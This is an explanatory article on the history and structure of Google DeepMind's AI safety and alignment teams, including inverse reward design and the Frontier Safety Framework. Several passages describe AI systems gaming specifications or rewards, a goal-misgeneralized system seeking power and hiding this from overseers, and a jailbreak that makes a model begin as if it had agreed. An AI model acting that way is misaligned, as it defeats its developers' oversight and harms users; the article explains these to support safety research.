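# Google DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment Organization: Its Creation under Anca Dragan in 2024 and What Followed

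## Safety work at DeepMind and Google before 2024

Google DeepMind builds Google's most capable artificial intelligence models, including the Gemini family. In February 2024 it announced an organization called AI Safety and Alignment, led by the computer scientist Anca Dragan. Dragan would lead both research on the risks of future AI and safety work on the Gemini models already in use. Both kinds of work predated the organization. The part of it that deals with catastrophic risk evolved from two older teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, as members of that part later wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*.

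DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It is best known outside the field for programs that beat champions at the board game Go and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some definitions are slightly less demanding. In the talk *System Two Safety*, DeepMind co-founder Legg (2023) counts an agent as AGI once it can do at least the sorts of thinking that people can typically do.

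Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work, which is the hard part. In 2023 developers trained chatbots largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they approved. If the judges cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training can reward the wrong one. DeepMind's Alignment team worked with a narrower notion of failure. Its May 2022 recruitment notice, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, described a system that knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers. By that definition, a chatbot is misaligned if it knows the right answer but gives another because its users will like it better, but not if it gets a sum wrong because it is bad at arithmetic.

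### Three kinds of safety work

People at Google and DeepMind used the word "safety" for at least three activities, which differ in what the researcher has to work on.

Safety training deals with a model that the public is using or soon will be. Google released the chatbot Bard in 2023, and that October Google DeepMind (2023) described Bard's safeguards in a reply to the British government. Google used RLHF to improve the answers, enforced its content rules with a mix of automated and human review, and gave users a thumbs-down button for false or offensive answers. Because users already encounter these faults, the people working on them find out fairly soon whether their work helped.

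Tests for dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a model could do if it, or somebody using it, tried. Rohin Shah, who led the Alignment team, explained the method in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Researchers train a model to do something dangerous in a simulation and see how far it gets. The further it gets, the stronger the precautions it needs. Shah did not count this as alignment work as such, but as a way to tell when a lab has to start arguing seriously about whether its models are aligned. DeepMind's models were not passing the tests convincingly at the time. In one exercise, a small model that had to avoid a particular word used it even after reasoning correctly, and at some length, that it should not.

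Researchers cannot test AI systems that do not yet exist, so they work by argument or look for a small version of the expected problem in a current model. One such problem is how a person could supervise an AI whose reasoning is too long or too clever to follow, which Google did not strictly need to solve in order to release Bard.

The activities overlap, and people at DeepMind disagreed, or at least differed in emphasis, about how far to separate them. Pushmeet Kohli, a research team leader there, told 80,000 Hours that making AI robust and reliable is no more a side-project than keeping a bridge standing is in bridge design. Bridge builders don't leave that job to a few specialists. The comparison fits AGI less well than it fits a model that engineers are building now, because AGI has no design yet for the safety work to be part of, and a team that thinks about AGI full time will tend to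 look like a side-project to everyone else.

### The teams, 2016 to early 2023

DeepMind had an AI safety group by late 2016, when Business Insider reported that it had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. Business Insider could not establish when the group had started. Two of the three had ties to people already worried about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with these risks. Leike was also a research associate at the institute of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Leike described his subject as how to give an agent a good objective and an incentive to act in people's interests, which he considered independent of how capable the agent is.

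An old DeepMind web page, *Safety and Ethics*, divides the technical work into specification (stating what a system should do), robustness (keeping it reliable when conditions change) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). It also lists a separate group, DeepMind Ethics & Society, whose ethicists and policy researchers studied the effects of AI on the public. The company has therefore long separated technical safety from social responsibility.

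By May 2022, DeepMind's technical safety group was called DeepMind Technical AGI Safety and had at least two subteams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. According to their joint recruitment notice, Alignment was to come up with approaches, and Scalable Alignment was to get the best ones working on the strongest models available.

The two teams therefore worked quite differently. Alignment ran many small projects at once and judged ideas partly by conceptual argument, which was fast but, as the team admitted, provided less useful feedback from reality. Researchers could start almost any project if they convinced a manager and enough collaborators and explained how it would reduce existential risk. Scalable Alignment ran fewer projects, mostly on large language models, and worked closely with the people who trained them.

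Scalable Alignment's plan had three parts, and the team argued that none of them was enough without the others. The first was to help human supervisors, for instance through debate, in which two AI agents argue for and against an answer before a human judge. But an agent might give persuasive reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer, so the second part was to find methods that tie explanations to the model's real reasoning. Supervisors would still need help with that reasoning, because it might run to terabytes, far more than anyone could read. Both methods could also miss rare failures, so the third part was to search for them by attacking the team's own models, a practice known as red-teaming.

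DeepMind used a form of safety training on Sparrow, a research chatbot, with later systems in mind. In ordinary RLHF, people rate whether an answer is good or bad. For Sparrow, as Shah explained to Wiblin and Harris, raters also judged whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against giving medical advice, and DeepMind trained a separate model of their judgement for each rule. It is easier for a model to learn whether an answer gives medical advice than whether it is good.

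A third group, Long-term Strategy and Governance, worked on institutions. In *DeepMind is hiring Long-term Strategy & Governance researchers*, it advertised for political scientists, economists, historians and philosophers who could identify the long-term risks and opportunities of AI and recommend better ways to govern it. A leader of the technical safety work added a note hoping that technical and governance researchers would design governance and alignment mechanisms together. Allan Dafoe led the team, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

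The fullest public picture of all three comes from March 2023, in slides that the alignment researchers published as *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*.

| Team | Lead | Projects in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable Alignment | Geoffrey Irving | Sparrow; feedback on how a model reaches its answers; red-teaming |
| Alignment | Rohin Shah | Capability tests (Mary Phuong); mechanistic interpretability (Vladimir Mikulik); goal misgeneralization (Shah); causal alignment (Tom Everitt); outreach inside DeepMind (Victoria Krakovna) |
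| Strategy & Governance | Allan Dafoe | Capability tests; work with institutions and inside DeepMind; "lots of other things" |

Mechanistic interpretability means studying the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out what procedure it carries out. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in new situations. The researchers thought the most likely route to catastrophe combined goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted. A system with the wrong goal might then seek power and hide this from the people overseeing it.

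The DeepMind researchers compared their plan with OpenAI's. Both labs were working on better human supervision, but the DeepMind researchers were less confident that this would work by default, so they put more weight on detecting problems through interpretability and capability tests. They noted that the slides represented the alignment team's views and that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them.

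### How Shah saw the teams' standing

Shah's interview came out on 9 June 2023, though he and Wiblin seem to have recorded it some weeks earlier, before DeepMind merged with Google Brain. He said he led one of DeepMind's two safety-focused teams and spent much of his time on "outreach and internal engagement". He wanted alignment to be more a part of how DeepMind saw all its core priorities.

Chatbots had improved quickly, and colleagues of Shah's who had treated DeepMind as a place to do interesting machine learning were starting to think that it might really build AGI, which made them more receptive to arguments about risk. Worried staff came to the safety team's chat channels to ask what anyone was going to do. Anxious people sought Shah out and excited people mostly did not, so he could not estimate the balance between them and did not think he had a good picture of the whole company.

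Shah also saw a commercial reason for the interest. Labs already had models capable enough for many useful products, he thought, but the difficulty of getting the models to behave as intended was holding those products back. He called this problem "the bottleneck", and it included the bias, privacy and disinformation issues his colleagues worked on as well as alignment. If he was right, the company had a motive to move safety researchers closer to its products whatever it thought about existential risk.

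Shah expected most of his influence to come from advice. He could imagine a lab building a dangerously powerful system and aligning it by an inferior method because nobody had asked the right people. He expected the better method to depend on unpublished practical knowledge, such as how to word instructions for human raters or how much effort to spend on red-teaming compared with interpretability. He therefore wanted to be technically up to date and senior enough to advise DeepMind's AGI projects. In this account, at least, the safety researchers relied more on persuasion than on formal authority.

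All this is the view of one employee, speaking in public about his employer. Shah himself wanted researchers outside the labs to work out what properties a responsible lab should have and how to verify them, because anyone inside would face a conflict of interest.

### The merger of April 2023

Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain within Google Research. Google Brain had produced the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, combined the two as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind. Hassabis told his staff about the merger in a note that Google DeepMind published.

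Hassabis gave speed as a main reason, saying the company needed to work faster, collaborate and execute better, and simplify its decision-making. He named Eli Collins vice-president of product and added Zoubin Ghahramani to the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. Hassabis, Legg, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Google's Jeff Dean were to choose its members.

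Hassabis wrote that the company would build more capable AI "safely and responsibly" and in a "bold and responsible way". Product and research each got a named leader that day, but safety did not. He named no safety team and did not say where the Alignment, Scalable Alignment or governance teams would sit in the new company. These omissions may not mean much, because the note was short and small research groups rarely appear in such announcements. Hassabis also acknowledged that staff would have many questions about what the change meant for their own teams.

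The merger put the safety teams in a single unit under Hassabis that was meant both to pursue AGI and to deliver research and products with Google's product divisions. Researchers who had joined a lab to think about AGI now worked for the company's main builder of commercial models.

### The Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council

Google DeepMind also had committees that reviewed other people's work. The older was the Responsibility and Safety Council, which by October 2023 had been meeting regularly for more than five years. Google DeepMind described the council's review process to the British government. When researchers proposed to build or update a model, a separate team, Responsible Development and Innovation, looked for ethical and safety risks. If it found any, it worked with the researchers on a written Ethics and Safety Assessment, which they revised as the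 model developed. The council read the assessment and the test results, then recommended whether the project should go ahead and, where needed, on what conditions.

Its members were senior leaders serving in rotation. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), which drew on an interview with the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, describes a more varied membership for what is probably the same committee: machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy staff. Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair the council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

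That web page also describes the AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which works with the older council and focuses on extreme risks from powerful future systems. In a later post, Google DeepMind (2025) described the AGI Safety Council's job as analysing AGI risk and recommending safety measures. The web page is undated and gives no start date for Legg's council, so its role at the company in late 2023 is less well documented than that of the Responsibility and Safety Council.

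The Responsibility and Safety Council was made up of people with other jobs, who met to review evidence that others had produced and give an opinion on a particular project. Research teams had full-time staff who invented methods, ran experiments and built tests. The council could recommend conditions that no research team had the standing to impose, but it could not discover that a model was deceptive unless a team had built a test for deception.

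In October 2023, Google DeepMind's tests for its deployed language models concentrated on harmful content, fairness and inclusion. It was still developing tests for the most serious risks: whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate people, or copy itself and adapt without human help. It was also exploring a scheme that would assign each frontier model a risk category before training, check during training that the model was not exceeding predictions, and apply matching precautions afterwards. Developers who wanted to relax those precautions would have to make their case to an expert committee.

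## The February 2024 announcement and Anca Dragan's appointment

Google DeepMind announced the AI Safety and Alignment organization in February 2024, ten months after the merger. The organization combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers specializing in generative AI. TechCrunch reported the news, and shorter articles followed, including WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) and CXOToday's *Govts Gear Up for AI Safety*.

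### Complaints about Gemini, and the stated aims

Journalists treated the organization partly as a response to Gemini's faults. WinBuzzer noted that Gemini would produce deceptive content when given the right prompt, and that surveys showed widespread public concern about AI-generated falsehoods in a US presidential election year. CXOToday cited reports that Google's and Microsoft's chatbots had made up Super Bowl statistics.

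These are different faults. A chatbot that writes election disinformation on request is doing what the user wants but Google does not. A chatbot that invents a football statistic may lack the right one and give no sign of it. The Alignment team's 2022 definition counted a system as failing only if it knowingly acted against its designers' wishes, so the invented statistic probably would not have qualified. The new organization used "alignment" for a wider range of problems than that team had.

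Its near-term aims included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children, and keeping models from amplifying bias and other injustices. DeepMind had already done some work of this kind, such as training Sparrow to follow a rule against giving medical advice. According to WinBuzzer, Google DeepMind promised to invest in ways of evaluating the risks, though it did not promise a model that never failed. WinBuzzer also reported some safeguards Dragan had in mind: models that allow for biases in their training data, monitoring that catches failures as they happen, and a step in which the model checks with the user before an important decision.

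Dragan also told TechCrunch that she wanted models to "know what they don't know". In *Anca Dragan*, a speaker biography on Underline that she wrote after taking the job, she describes her teams as responsible for the safety of the current Gemini models and for keeping safety in step with Gemini's growing capabilities. She mentions both "present-day harms and catastrophic risks". She also wants models to resist deliberate attacks, to help people oversee them in an informed way, and to account for people's different values.

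CXOToday called the move an attempt to catch up with OpenAI, which had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, and complained that Google had not explained how the organization would work or what new jobs it would create. That complaint was fair, since Google DeepMind had published a list of aims and named a leader but said very little about budgets, staff numbers or who could stop a release.

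### Whether the AGI safety team was new

Both outlets reported that the organization would include a new AGI safety team working alongside Scalable Alignment in London. CXOToday asked why Google needed two groups for one problem and suggested that the point was to generate activity.

Neither article mentioned the Alignment team, which Shah was leading in 2023 and which had divided the work with Scalable Alignment since at least May 2022. A reader could easily have concluded that Scalable Alignment was DeepMind's only such team. Shah later wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that DeepMind had had an AGI safety team of some kind since 2016.

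Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described a gradual change. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, their summary of recent work, first appeared that August and says their team had "evolved" into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) since its previous update. It does not date the change or mention a separate team founded in February. It also calls ASAT the main team at Google DeepMind for technical work on existential risk. If Google DeepMind did create a separate AGI safety team in February, it had probably become part of ASAT by August.

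What changed can be pieced together from the teams' own posts:

- **Name.** In 2022 the researchers belonged to DeepMind Technical AGI Safety. By August 2024 they belonged to ASAT.
- **Leadership.** In March 2023 Irving, Shah and Dafoe each led one of the older teams. By August 2024 Shah and Dafoe were leading ASAT together with Dragan and Dave Orr, and Irving was not on the list.
- **Grouping.** ASAT now sat in the same organization as the team responsible for safety training of the current Gemini models, and Dragan headed the whole organization.
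- **People.** Some of the staff were new, because the AGI safety researchers were hiring in both 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind published no list of who joined as part of the February announcement.

Most likely, the "new" AGI safety team was largely the old one with a new name, a new head and some recruits. It may instead have begun as a separate group of new hires and merged with the older teams over the following months. Either way, the research itself was not new in 2024. The more important change was that people working on hypothetical systems now had the same boss as people working on Gemini.

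### Dragan's career

Dragan trained as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, where she did her doctorate on legible motion planning, which means planning a robot's movements so that people watching can tell what it is about to do. She then joined the University of California, Berkeley, where she runs the InterACT Lab. The lab works on algorithms for machines that interact with people, such as self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers and software that helps someone control a device through a brain implant. She also helped found the Berkeley AI Research Lab and is a lead investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley centre for AI safety research.

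She already had a connection to Google through Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. An earlier biography, *Anca Dragan*, lists her as a staff research scientist there, advising the team that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's movements. In the later Underline biography, she says she consulted for Waymo for six years and helped plan how to deploy a safety-critical system that relied more and more on machine learning. This was useful preparation for the Gemini half of her new post, because a company putting cars on public roads has to decide when a learned system is safe enough to use, a question academic alignment research can usually leave aside.

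When Google DeepMind announced the organization, Dragan planned to split her time between it and her Berkeley lab. She later went on leave from Berkeley to run the organization, according to the same biography, which is undated. Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), a podcast episode from that August, introduces her as "lead for AI safety and alignment".

Dragan had begun to connect her robotics research to chatbots before the appointment. In October 2023 she gave a talk at Berkeley on how lessons from training robots could apply to large language models, as Brown reported in *AI agents that do what we want*. In an undated statement to the Future of Life Institute, published as *Anca Dragan*, she called herself "highly skeptical" that progress in AI could be extrapolated to general AI any time soon. She was still worried, because she thought current methods of designing AI could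 not avoid negative side effects, and that these could be catastrophic for society even with capable but narrow systems.

This view helps explain why one person might want to run both kinds of safety work. If the main danger is a system that pursues a badly chosen objective, a present-day product and a future AGI can go wrong for the same reason, though the damage would differ enormously. In a July 2025 conference talk, *What to optimize for*, Dragan described moving from work on a robot's arm to self-driving cars and then to Gemini, and said she had cared throughout less about how to optimize an objective than about what the objective should be.

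### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Dragan wrote with four Berkeley colleagues, shows the idea most clearly. It starts from a common way of controlling a robot. An engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the robot points for some outcomes and takes points away for others, and the robot acts to score as many points as it can. But engineers write the rule with particular situations in mind, and they test the robot and adjust the rule only until the robot behaves well in those situations.

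In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and penalizes it for driving on grass, but she does not think about lava. When the robot meets lava, its reward function scores the lava more or less arbitrarily, and the robot may drive straight in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, not as a definition of it, and consider what she might have wanted given that she wrote this reward for those surroundings. A reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's grass and dirt as the one she wrote, so her choice gives the robot no reason to prefer one over the other.

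The robot does this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. In slightly simplified notation:

P(w | d) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f(d)) / Z(w)

Here d is the reward the designer wrote, and w is a candidate for the reward the designer meant. Each lists the points per square for each kind of terrain. f(d) counts the squares of each kind that the robot would cross in the training environment if it followed d, so w·f(d) is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and β sets how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. Z(w) sums exp(β w·f) over every reward the designer could have written, which stops a candidate from gaining probability just because it gives a high score to everything.

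To illustrate the formula, suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over two squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. The designer's reward subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. Lava is not on the map, so its value stays at zero. A robot following this reward takes the dirt route.

Suppose the robot considers four equally likely candidates for the true reward, the designer could have written any of them, and β is 1. If the written reward is the true one, the dirt route is worth −2 and the grass route −6. The robot would have taken the dirt route under three of the four possible rewards and the grass route under one, so the formula gives e⁻² / (3e⁻² + e⁻⁶), or about 0.331. The two candidates that differ from the written reward only about lava get the same figure. The last candidate rewards grass more than dirt, which makes the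 dirt route worth −6 and the grass route −2, so its figure is e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + e⁻²), or about 0.017. Scaling the four figures to add up to one gives the probabilities below.

The robot then works on a new map, where it can either take a shortcut across one square of lava or detour over four squares of dirt. The last two columns give each route's value under each candidate.

| Candidate for the true reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability | Lava shortcut | Dirt detour |
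|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the designer wrote it | −1 | −3 | 0 | 32.8% | 0 | −4 |
| Lava is disastrous | −1 | −3 | −20 | 32.8% | −20 | −4 |
| Lava is valuable | −1 | −3 | +20 | 32.8% | +20 | −4 |
| Grass is better than dirt | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | −12 |

The robot puts more than 98% of the probability on candidates that prefer dirt to grass, but still treats the three possible values of lava as equally likely. Raising β would make the robot rely more on the designer's choice, but this would not help because that choice had nothing to do with lava.

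A robot that takes the written reward literally picks the shortcut, because 0 is better than −4. Perhaps surprisingly, so does a robot that averages over the four candidates. The good and bad possibilities for lava cancel out, so the shortcut averages 0 and the detour about −4.1. Averaging throws away the uncertainty that the robot has just worked out, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out. Their robot instead compares the worst cases. The shortcut could be worth −20 and the detour at worst −12, so it takes the detour. (Their full method also scores each route against a reference point, such as the behaviour seen in training. That does not change the choice here.)

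### What the experiments found

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using the method ended up on lava squares less often than robots that took the reward literally.

The simplest version gave the robot an explicit signal for lava, which is unrealistic because a designer who forgot about lava would be unlikely to build a detector for it. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided lava when the designer based the reward directly on those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no category for lava and could label it as the target.

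Another test dealt with reward hacking, which is specification gaming with a reward function. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A literal robot would go to such a square if the sensor its reward relied on registered a target. The cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed, because it couldn't tell from the training maps which sensor the designer had cared about.

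The table also shows a drawback of this method. If the unfamiliar square had been worth +20, the cautious robot would have missed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that a robot planning this way avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. They expected the solution to be for the robot to go back to the designer with questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up paper by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), did roughly that. Its system asked a person to choose between reward functions, and picked the questions whose answers would be most informative. It did substantially better in new environments than the original method. Rohin Shah, the second author, was then a doctoral student at CHAI, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. Dragan came from outside the organization, but she already knew the field and people in it. When she became its head, Shah, who had built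 on her research, was one of the people leading its AGI safety work.

### From lava to Gemini

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot needs "the right kind of uncertainty" and should "know what it knows and what it doesn't". Dragan used nearly the same words about models when she took over the organization. The safeguard of having a model check with the user before an important decision also resembles what the 2017 paper recommended for a robot that cannot tell what its designer would want.

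The resemblance is limited. For a chatbot, "knowing what you don't know" can mean recognizing that it lacks a fact, such as a Super Bowl statistic, or recognizing that it does not know what people would want it to do in an unfamiliar situation. Inverse reward design addresses only the second, so a model could be quite certain that its users want true statistics and still make them up.

Inverse reward design would also be hard to apply to a model like Gemini. It assumes that the true reward is a simple weighted sum of measurable features, and that the candidate rewards include something close to it. It has to work out how the robot would behave under different rewards, which is manageable on a small grid but not for a model that can be asked about almost anything. There is no public evidence that Google DeepMind has used the method to train Gemini.

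The underlying problem remained on the organization's agenda. In their 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues wrote that even perfect oversight of a model during training might not be enough, because the model could still behave badly in situations unlike those it was trained on. They listed uncertainty estimation, adversarial training and monitoring among the areas that would need investment.

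## Teams, remits and reporting lines by August 2024

Six months after the announcement, the organization had three parts: the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. Shah and colleagues described this structure in their summary of 20 August 2024, which they reposted in October. The summary is almost entirely about ASAT, with one clause on each of the other two teams. Most of the public evidence about those two comes from job advertisements, a speaker's biography and ASAT members' answers to readers' questions.

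ASAT itself had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety.

| Team | Place in the organization | Remit | Leader | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Alignment | Half of ASAT | Supervising and understanding AI systems that may become more capable than people | ASAT's leadership team; no separate head named | Papers, experiments, interpretability tools |
| Frontier Safety | Half of ASAT | Preparing Google for models that could cause extreme harm | ASAT's leadership team; no separate head named | The Frontier Safety Framework; tests for dangerous capabilities |
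| Gemini Safety | Alongside ASAT | Safety training for the current Gemini models | Not named | Changes to the models; automated red-teaming; few papers |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Alongside ASAT | Alignment when people's values and viewpoints differ | Verena Rieser, its founder | Research, evaluation methods, data from human raters |

Dragan headed the organization and also belonged to ASAT's leadership team, along with Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shah and colleagues listed the four without saying who was responsible for what. Shah may have run AGI Alignment and Dafoe Frontier Safety, but this is only a guess based on their having led the old Alignment and governance teams, respectively. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) named Shah alone as ASAT's leader.

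Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was ASAT's executive sponsor. The title usually means a senior person who backs a team and may or may not manage anyone on it. Google did not reserve it for line managers. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 memo to staff, Pichai wrote that Hiroshi Lockheimer, who had worked on Android and Chrome, would try out a new role as "executive sponsor of Japan" among other projects. That role probably did not involve managing everyone at Google in Japan. Legg's title shows that a founder supported ASAT, but not that Shah or Dragan reported to him.

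### The two halves of ASAT

AGI Alignment had subteams for mechanistic interpretability and for what most researchers call scalable oversight. Shah and colleagues preferred the name "amplified oversight". They wanted to supervise any single output about as well as if a person fully understood why the AI had produced it, even if the AI was far better than people at the task. They used "monitoring" for the separate problem of checking very large numbers of outputs.

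The group mostly produced papers and tools for other researchers. It published theoretical work on debate between AI systems and released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying the internal workings of two of Google's small open models. None of this had to be ready in time for a particular Gemini release.

Frontier Safety's work was more closely tied to the company's decisions. In March 2023 both the Alignment team and the governance team were working on tests for dangerous capabilities. By August 2024 Frontier Safety was responsible for the tests and had run them on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2. It had concentrated on people misusing a model, and was starting to consider models that cause harm on their own.

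Frontier Safety also developed the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google's published protocol for detecting and responding to severe risks from its most capable models. The FSF defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar protocols, but Google used its frontier models in many products across the company, whereas a smaller lab might have one chatbot and one service for developers. The small Frontier Safety team therefore had to write a policy that people well outside Google DeepMind would accept and carry out.

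In early 2025 Shah wrote that ASAT researchers generally still chose their own projects, much as the Alignment team had in 2022. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often, presumably because new models need testing whether or not anyone wants to do it. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called the figure completely made up. He attributed this influence partly to his formal authority and partly to people agreeing with him or deferring to him.

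### Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment

Gemini Safety was responsible for the behaviour of models already in use. An undated advertisement for a research scientist on the team, which the job board Zero G Talent copied, listed significant experience of post-training as a requirement. Post-training is the stage in which developers take a model already trained on a vast amount of text and train it to behave as they want. The advertisement also listed, as preferred, experience of building reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and of taking research from concept to product.

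Dragan wanted models to account for differences in people's judgements, and the Voices of All in Alignment (VOICES) team was responsible for this work. Developers train models on people's judgements, but safety training tends to hide the disagreements among them. The team's founder, Verena Rieser, had been a professor at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where she directed a natural language processing laboratory.

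An advertisement for a VOICES research engineer on the job board Apply4U listed Bard as a product, so Google probably wrote it before renaming Bard as Gemini in February 2024. The engineer would develop ways of building different viewpoints and values into AI systems, including "fair, democratic, & inclusive algorithms", collect data from people, and look for harms from current and future AI. Google wanted someone who planned to affect real products on a timescale between "immediately" and "a few years", which puts VOICES's timescale between those of Gemini Safety and most of ASAT.

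Rieser's undated biography for Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference, places VOICES "within the GenAI Unit", but Shah and colleagues place it within Dragan's organization. Both would be right if the organization was part of a generative AI unit, or the team may have moved from one to the other.

### The line between Gemini Safety and ASAT

Discussing the August summary with readers, Shah's team said it drew no sharp line between Gemini Safety and ASAT. Most Gemini Safety projects and several ASAT projects focused on safety methods that researchers could try on existing models.

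Two projects, for example, could plausibly have belonged to either team. On ASAT, Alex Turner was working on activation steering, a technique he had helped to invent, which changes how a model behaves by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. On Gemini Safety, an intern was the first author of a paper arguing that safety training often affects little more than the first few words of an answer. An attacker who makes the model begin as though it had already agreed, for instance, may then get the harmful answer.

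The teams differed more in their main purpose. One reader thought that attacking current models and training them to resist attacks should be ASAT's "bread and butter", since a company that owns the models can do this better than outsiders. A member of ASAT disagreed, arguing that most product safety work has little to do with the usual problems of AGI safety, especially misalignment, and that a team doing only that work would slow its research roughly tenfold.

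ASAT still wanted to do some of this work, because practical projects reveal problems that nobody would have foreseen through argument alone, and because it needed experience for when it would have to put its own research into practice. The ASAT member also limited the objection to a period when models were "still not that capable". The two kinds of work should overlap more as models improve, so by this reasoning ASAT should do more of what Gemini Safety does.

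Gemini Safety did a lot of automated red-teaming, in which software generates the attacks, but Google DeepMind rarely published this work. Shah's team said this was mainly because it mostly involved making known research techniques work in a product. Getting an existing method to run inside Gemini without damaging anything else may take months and yield little to publish. Google might also prefer to keep the details from attackers, though the team did not give this as a reason. Anyone who judges the organization by its papers will therefore overestimate how much of its effort went into ASAT's kind of research.

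Gemini Safety and ASAT remained separate teams. In early 2025 Gemini Safety, but not ASAT, was hiring in Zurich. In June 2026 an advertisement on BYP Network still listed a post in Gemini Safety that involved working closely with the AGI safety team.

### Four invented cases

The cases below are invented. They show where four different problems would probably have gone in August 2024, judging by the teams' remits.

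If Gemini told a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of paracetamol, Gemini Safety would probably deal with it, because the fault is in a current model. More training could correct the fault but might also cause new ones, such as leaving Gemini unwilling to answer a nurse's question about doses. When Wiblin interviewed him again in December 2025, Shah said that a single set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, so a change that improves safety can unexpectedly spoil something else. Engineers can change a filter outside the model more quickly and aim it at particular questions, though filters cannot solve every problem.

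ASAT's research might help too. ASAT's Sebastian Farquhar was lead author of a *Nature* paper on detecting made-up answers with a measure called semantic entropy. In its simplest form, the method is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. If Gemini answered the question about the toddler ten times, and five answers gave one dose, three gave a second and two gave a third, the entropy would be −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0. High entropy suggests the model is guessing, but a model that has firmly learned the wrong dose also scores 0. Shah and colleagues noted that other teams at Google were already developing this work further, so a method from ASAT could reach products without ASAT having to build it in.

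If Google were training a model that might help somebody carry out cyberattacks, Frontier Safety would test it. Suppose the test has 20 hacking tasks, and the team believes that a model able to solve 15 of them could do severe harm. The team would set its alarm threshold lower, say at 10. If a model solves 6 and the next version is unlikely to solve more than 4 or 5 extra tasks, Google could reasonably release that version on the strength of the earlier test. Shah said in the December 2025 interview that the FSF had relied on this kind of safety buffer since its first version. The reasoning holds only if abilities improve fairly smoothly, as Shah thought they did, because a sudden jump from 6 tasks to 16 would cross both thresholds at once.

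If the model solved 11 tasks, the alarm would go off before the model was dangerous. Google would then have to choose precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft, restricting who could use the model, or having Gemini Safety train it to refuse requests for help with attacks. In August 2024 Frontier Safety was still working out which precautions should go with which CCL, so the alarm would have led to a discussion more than a fixed procedure.

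Some of the defences would also have been new. Shah recalled that Google DeepMind for a time did not try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, because its models were not yet capable enough for their misuse to worry the company much. That position makes sense for weak models, but it requires tests like Frontier Safety's to show in time when a model is no longer weak.

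A third problem is that human raters cannot check some answers. Suppose Gemini reviews 200,000 lines of hospital software and reports that no outsider can read the patients' records. A rater cannot go through all that code, and may approve the report just because it sounds thorough. Researchers in AGI Alignment would work on this problem.

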